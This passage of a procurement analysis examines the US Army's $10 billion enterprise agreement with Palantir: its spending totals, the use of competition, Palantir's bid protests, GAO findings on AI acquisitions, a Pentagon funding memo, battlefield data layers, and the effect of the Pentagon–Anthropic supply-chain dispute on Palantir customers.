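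#### Why the totals differ

The trackers disagree mainly because they copied the official records at different times. HigherGov's page for the whole agreement, last updated on 20 August 2025, shows only $13.8 million. Orders can also grow quickly after the Army signs them. The Army placed the Forces Command order on the day of the agreement. HigherGov listed it at $10.0 million in August 2025, and by December it had reached $52.0 million.

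The discrepancy is larger for Vantage, where Federal Compass counts $21.2 million, less than a third of the amount in the official record. The total by spring 2026 is about $608 million after correcting the Vantage and Maven figures and adding two items. These are the four 2026 orders above with known obligations, and $3.0 million for the intelligence school. The true figure is probably higher, because this sum leaves out some small orders and all later ones.

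That is about 6% of the ceiling, committed when the agreement was about eight months old, or roughly 7% of the way through its ten years. If buyers kept committing money at the same rate, they would use most of the $10 billion. The rate may be misleading, since the Maven order runs until 2029 and some of its money could cover later years. Still, the ceiling now looks like a plausible forecast of spending, even though no one is required to spend that much.

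More than 60% of the $608 million pays for Maven, the Navy licences and other orders for users beyond the Army, while Vantage accounts for about 11%. The agreement therefore matters beyond the Army, and the $10 billion is not the price of Vantage.

Some other Palantir purchases may not belong in the total. In August 2026, Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026) described a memo in which Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, pledged up to $243.9 million for Palantir software through March 2027. The memo names no contract, so the pledge may overlap with orders in the table. *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (Terrill, 2026) reports a $48.1 million contract for ammunition software. That contract followed a competition, but the Army's announcement does not make clear whether the Army bought the software through the agreement.

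#### The Vantage order

Nextgov's *The Army’s giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* reported that Garciga had named Vantage among the products the Army would buy through the agreement. The Army let the 2024 Vantage contract end on 15 December 2025 instead of using its options to extend it, and placed the one-year order, again without competition.

The Army had obligated $103.4 million under the 2024 contract, according to Voidly, compared with $68.9 million for the new order. The public records do not show whether both amounts cover the same users, computing capacity and support, so the difference is not good evidence of a discount. Some work may also have moved to other orders. In March 2026, for example, the office that pays for Vantage placed a separate order worth up to $2.9 million for a Personnel Data Environment, according to HigherGov. To show a saving, the Army would need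 to publish quantities and unit prices for both years.

The Vantage order expires on 15 December 2026 and has no extension option. No renewal had appeared in public records by early December, but the Army tends to renew Vantage late, so this is not a sign that it plans to leave. The Army signed the 2024 contract two days before the previous one ran out, and the 2025 order began four days before the 2024 contract ended.

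## Competition after the agreement and dependence on commercial AI firms

In a March 2026 statement written by Lynch, the Army promises competition only for orders outside the work it consolidated from earlier contracts. Outsiders would have to know what the 75 Palantir contracts covered to check whether the Army keeps that promise. The Army's notice, which BidNet Direct reprints, does not list the contracts, so the best available test is to look at individual purchases.

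### Three purchases after the agreement

In March 2026 the Army's contracting office at Redstone placed a $4.52 million order for Paraline, a property accountability tool. According to HigherGov (2026), the order covers its "deployment, sustainment, and integration" across Army units. Sustainment normally means keeping an existing system running, so some version of Paraline probably existed already. The record does not show who built it or whether one of the 75 contracts paid for it.

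A month earlier the same office had ordered a new $4.23 million user interface for the Logistics Modernization Program, an existing Army logistics system. The order record from HigherGov (2026) does not show whether Palantir had worked on the system's interface before.

The Army held no competition for either order, saying both times that only one company could supply the product or service. Many firms design user interfaces, so for the interface order this reason holds only if the Army had already decided to build the interface on Palantir's software. HigherGov also describes both orders as "full & open" in its summaries, which probably means only that the Army did not reserve the work for small businesses.

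For the ammunition contract of September 2026, by contrast, the Army compared vendors in three phases over six weeks, Terrill reports. It judged how well they could combine data from separate older systems, forecast needs and support soldiers with a poor connection or none. Palantir won the $48.1 million contract to replace nine systems, with 12 months to develop the software and five more years to support it. Terrill does not report who else competed.

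| Purchase | Did the work exist before? | Could rivals bid? | Bought under the agreement? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property accountability, $4.5 million | Probably, but Palantir's earlier role is unclear | No | Yes | HigherGov |
| Logistics user interface, $4.2 million | The system did, but Palantir's earlier role is unclear | No | Yes | HigherGov |
| Ammunition software, $48.1 million | Yes, in nine older systems | Yes | Unclear | Terrill |

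The ammunition award is the best evidence that the Army is keeping its promise, because it is worth more than five times the other two purchases combined. The two smaller orders do not confirm or break the promise. Even if both were new work, the Army could point out that its rules allow an order after an approved sole-source justification.

The order from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) for a trial of Palantir's software is more likely to be new work awarded without competition. HigherGov lists it as not competed. DISA is not part of the Army and was still evaluating the product, so the purchase was probably not a continuation of the Army's old contracts. Trying software without a competition is reasonable, but it gives Palantir a head start if DISA later buys a full system. The order number dates the purchase to fiscal 2025, before Lynch's statement, though the Army had already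 promised in May 2025 that the agreement would not replace competition on future programmes.

The Army could settle most of these doubts by publishing the list of 75 contracts and marking each new order as a continuation or as new work.

### The case that the agreement favours Palantir

Sacra, an investment research firm, argues in *Procurement Pathway Favors Palantir Over Govini* that the agreement lets Palantir bundle jobs that agencies might otherwise split among specialist companies. Its example is Govini, whose Ark software traces a weapon's suppliers and flags foreign dependencies. An Army office that already uses Foundry might add a similar function to its next Palantir order without considering Ark.

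Govini has had its own government-wide purchasing agreement, worth up to $919 million, since April 2025, so it is a poor example of a company that cannot compete. The argument applies better to smaller companies without one.

Critics can also point out that about half of the $3.2 billion in federal obligations Palantir has received since 2024 came without competition, according to data from the contract tracker GovTribe cited by Defense One. Across the government, uncompeted contracts made up 14.8% of awards in the first half of 2026. The two figures may not be comparable, because the article does not specify whether the 14.8% measures money or the number of contracts. A company that already runs many systems will also tend to receive more uncompeted renewals than a newcomer.

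Palantir also does well in more open procedures. In fiscal 2025 it won $27 million through commercial solutions openings, a simplified way to buy new technology, partly meant to attract new suppliers. That was 40% of the unclassified money spent this way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026). The sum is small, and most of it came from one $19.6 million award by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

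#### The Army's reply

Danielle Moyer, the Army contracting executive, defended the agreement in Defense One (2025) as a way to avoid paying one vendor different prices for the same thing. That argument supports merging Palantir's contracts but doesn't explain why the Army should choose Palantir over a rival.

The Army's better answer is that it offers other companies the same arrangement. The U.S. Army (2026) says it gave the defence technology company Anduril an enterprise contract on 13 March 2026, and Lynch writes that the next phase should consolidate hundreds more contracts. That should help other large suppliers more than start-ups that have never sold to the Army and so have no contracts to consolidate.

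Some work around Palantir's software also remains open to other firms. Defense-Aerospace's *U.S. Army Consolidates Software Buying Under $10B Deal With Palantir* expects resellers to lose business but integrators to keep doing data engineering and connecting other systems. The integrators would compete for work involving Foundry, which puts little pressure on Palantir to lower its prices.

### Palantir's protests against custom-built systems

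Palantir's main argument for its place in government is that agencies waste money when they build software they could buy. It repeated this argument on 20 July 2026 in a protest to GAO against the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

The Defense Intelligence Agency wanted to hire a company under an existing contract to develop ASTRA, a platform for technical research and analysis. Washington Technology's *Palantir invokes its favorite law again* (2026) reports that Palantir said it already had a commercial product that could do the job. Palantir relied on the 1994 law it had used against the Army a decade earlier.

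DIA withdrew the ASTRA solicitation four days later to review its strategy, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. A GAO docket entry, *Palantir USG, Inc. (Unknown)* (2026), shows a dismissed Palantir protest against DIA. The entry does not name the solicitation, but it probably refers to this case. The withdrawal suggests that DIA saw some risk in defending its plan, but it does not show that Palantir's product would have met the agency's needs.

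#### The dispute over MARS

Palantir had filed another protest in May over MARS, a system DIA had been developing for eight years to replace one from the Cold War. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Palantir argued that the agency was trying to build the system from scratch, with unreliable results, and refusing to consider a commercial product. DIA replied that MARS used "predominantly commercial off the shelf software" in a modular, open design.

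The May protest was probably separate from the ASTRA dispute, since GAO's docket entry *Palantir USG, Inc. (47QFCA26R0023)* (2026) lists it under a solicitation from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency. Inside Unmanned Systems, however, treats the protest as an earlier round of that dispute.

If DIA's description is right, both sides wanted commercial software and disagreed about how to buy it. Palantir sells one platform whose parts already work together, which can save years of integration. An agency that buys parts from several suppliers has to integrate them itself, but it can later replace one part without replacing everything. The Army and Palantir had the same disagreement over the DCGS-A intelligence system in 2016.

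#### When custom software also ties the buyer in

A 2025 protest supports Palantir's position more strongly. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) planned to award work on its Prometheus project to a single company, which had developed the software under a government research programme for small businesses. DIA said it could not hold a competition because it lacked software rights and documentation to share with bidders (Washington Technology, *Palantir challenges DIA's sole-source contract plan*, 2025). A government can therefore become as dependent on one supplier by paying for custom software as by buying a commercial product.

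Palantir argued that DIA's plan violated the Competition in Contracting Act as well as the 1994 law. GAO dismissed the protest after DIA took corrective action. Yet the Army had given a similar reason, Palantir's ownership of its software, for renewing Vantage without competition in 2024. Palantir's objection to DIA's plan is also a good argument for testing the market before the next Vantage renewal.

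A senior national security official in the Trump administration told Axios that the White House wanted any company to be able to compete for DIA's work. The commercial preference helps achieve that when an agency plans to build its own system, but it does much less once an agency has chosen one commercial supplier and wants to keep it.

### GAO on purchases led by vendors

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), requested by Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis, reviewed 13 AI purchases by four federal agencies. It did not cover Vantage or the enterprise agreement, but several of its findings apply to both.

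GAO distinguishes between purchases in which an agency first defines what it needs and those in which a vendor introduces an AI tool the agency didn't request. GSA, for example, bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot. Agencies can get new technology faster this way, but a contract without terms for AI can leave them with unexpected costs or a model that becomes less reliable over time.

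The Army defined the original Vantage dashboard, but Palantir has since offered new AI tools. Before relying on each tool, the Army would need to decide what the tool should do and how to test it.

Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO that they met a deadline by ordering an AI planning tool through an existing contract, but the contract's terms did not let them require the vendor to test the tool after the award. Orders under the Palantir agreement could have the same problem if its standard terms leave out such tests.

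#### Prices and data rights

The Army has refused at least one expensive AI licence. Proposals for the XM-30, a planned infantry combat vehicle, included licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which GAO reports would have exceeded $500 million a year for the whole fleet. The Army rejected the offer and is looking for cheaper terms. A buyer can refuse such a price far more easily before its vehicles depend on the software.

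GAO also reviewed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Maven programme, which uses AI to find possible targets in imagery. Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of the original Project Maven, but GAO reviewed the agency's own contracts. Officials said the Defense Department had funded the programme without well-defined requirements so that it could start quickly. They later found that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables, so they began adding performance measures to follow-on contracts. They also reported giving several vendors small contracts to test their products before making larger commitments.

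Officials at all the agencies GAO studied had trouble settling who would own data and software. GAO found that the agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases, including contract terms that had worked. It recommended that they start, and the Defense Department agreed. Such a collection could give the Army tested clauses on data rights when it next negotiates with Palantir.

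### The "Funding Palantir" memo

Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, pledged up to $243.9 million in a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir", dated 4 August 2026. He told the Pentagon's acquisition chief and comptroller to provide the money and to work with the armed services on options for further funding until the end of 2028. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026) reports that Feinberg justified the funding by saying Palantir was improving the department's understanding of delays in producing and maintaining "critical munitions and delivery vehicles".

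Feinberg did not specify which products the department would buy or which budgets would pay for them. Defense One adds that he gave none of the reasons federal rules accept for avoiding competition, such as urgency or the lack of another responsible supplier. The memo names no contract, so it is unclear whether the money will go through the Army's enterprise agreement.

These omissions do not make the spending unlawful. Contracting officers can document their reasons when they place an order, and some of the work might continue under existing contracts. But Feinberg named the supplier and the amount at the start, which makes it harder for more junior officials to conclude that another company would be better.

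A department official told DefenseScoop that the memo was "standard practice" and that the department issues similar ones for many companies. The official linked the memo to Business Operators for National Defense (BOND), a programme that the Pentagon launched in February 2026 to bring private-sector executives into military procurement. The official declined to name other contractors whose work with BOND had led to such a memo. The official's claim may be true, and the department could support it by releasing a similar memo about another company. Palantir did not respond to DefenseScoop's questions.

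### Shared data layers for battlefield command

Palantir also supplies part of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's programme to connect commanders, soldiers and weapons through shared software and networks. Anduril had led a version for the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado, and Lockheed Martin had led another for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. On 22 June 2026 the Army announced that Anduril would lead a common data layer for both. Breaking Defense (2026) called this the programme's first major contract award beyond the prototype stage.

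The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) describes three main suppliers:

- Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry together move data between the battlefield and the cloud. Prior (2026) describes Lattice as the tactical layer and Foundry as the cloud layer.
- Raft, a software company, provides registries of the available data and services, tools for converting data, and a way to connect separate data sources.

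In a March 2026 exercise, soldiers used Lattice to feed aerial surveillance into the command system. In the design Prior describes, Foundry would make such information available to cloud applications, where staff could combine it with other data.

Lockheed still leads the wider system for the 25th Infantry Division, including its applications, hardware and networks. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Army and the companies described the work of Lockheed and Anduril as complementary.

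The arrangement spreads the work among more companies than Vantage does, and Palantir is not in charge. But the Army now plans to use Foundry in both divisions, including the one whose system Lockheed leads. If the Army extends the common layer to more divisions, replacing Foundry would affect all of them at once. On balance, the decision probably makes the Army more reliant on Palantir and newly reliant on Anduril.

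How hard it would be to replace Foundry depends on the connections between the layers. If the Army controls the specifications for those connections and tests them with another supplier's software, it could replace the cloud layer and keep Lattice. If Anduril and Palantir connect their products through private interfaces, the Army might have to replace both.

### Anthropic's models inside Palantir products

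A customer that buys AI through Palantir may also depend on the company that makes the underlying model. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showed this dependence.

#### How the dispute began

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Its terms barred using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the department to require that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 26 February, Anthropic refused such a term.

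On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days (by 2 September) at the latest.

#### The two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two legal designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one of them illegal and permanently blocked it. She concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for resisting unrestricted use of Claude (Prior, 2026, *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban*).

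The federal appeals court in Washington heard the other case and upheld the second designation on 25 September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The decision did not overturn Lin's because this was a separate challenge under a 2018 procurement security law. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude created a national-security risk covered by the law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

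On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse, writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

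#### What it means for Palantir's customers

The appeals court's ruling covers Claude in the department's information systems whether the department or one of its contractors put it there. The Army could therefore lose a model it uses through Palantir, even if it has no contract with the model's developer. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

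According to Prior, Claude was central to Palantir's Maven Smart System. He wrote in August that Lin's ruling would probably spare Palantir a slow and costly rewrite of how Maven directs work to models on classified networks. The September decision meant Palantir might need that rewrite after all.

Palantir's executives present the risk as manageable. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer, told investors that the company's product lets customers "switch out models". He said Palantir had brought in a model from the chipmaker Nvidia and, within 24 hours, identified five production tasks on which the model beat leading competitors.

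Both accounts can be right. Connecting another model may take a day, but the new model may respond differently to the same instructions, and staff would have to check its answers before using them in military work. Success on five tasks is evidence that replacement is possible, but it does not show how long replacing Claude throughout Maven would take.

Some Army organisations buy Maven, so the removal order may have affected them. It is unclear which of them used Claude, or whether Army Vantage ever did. The Army could prepare for a similar dispute by having Palantir identify the model behind each important workflow and by testing a substitute.
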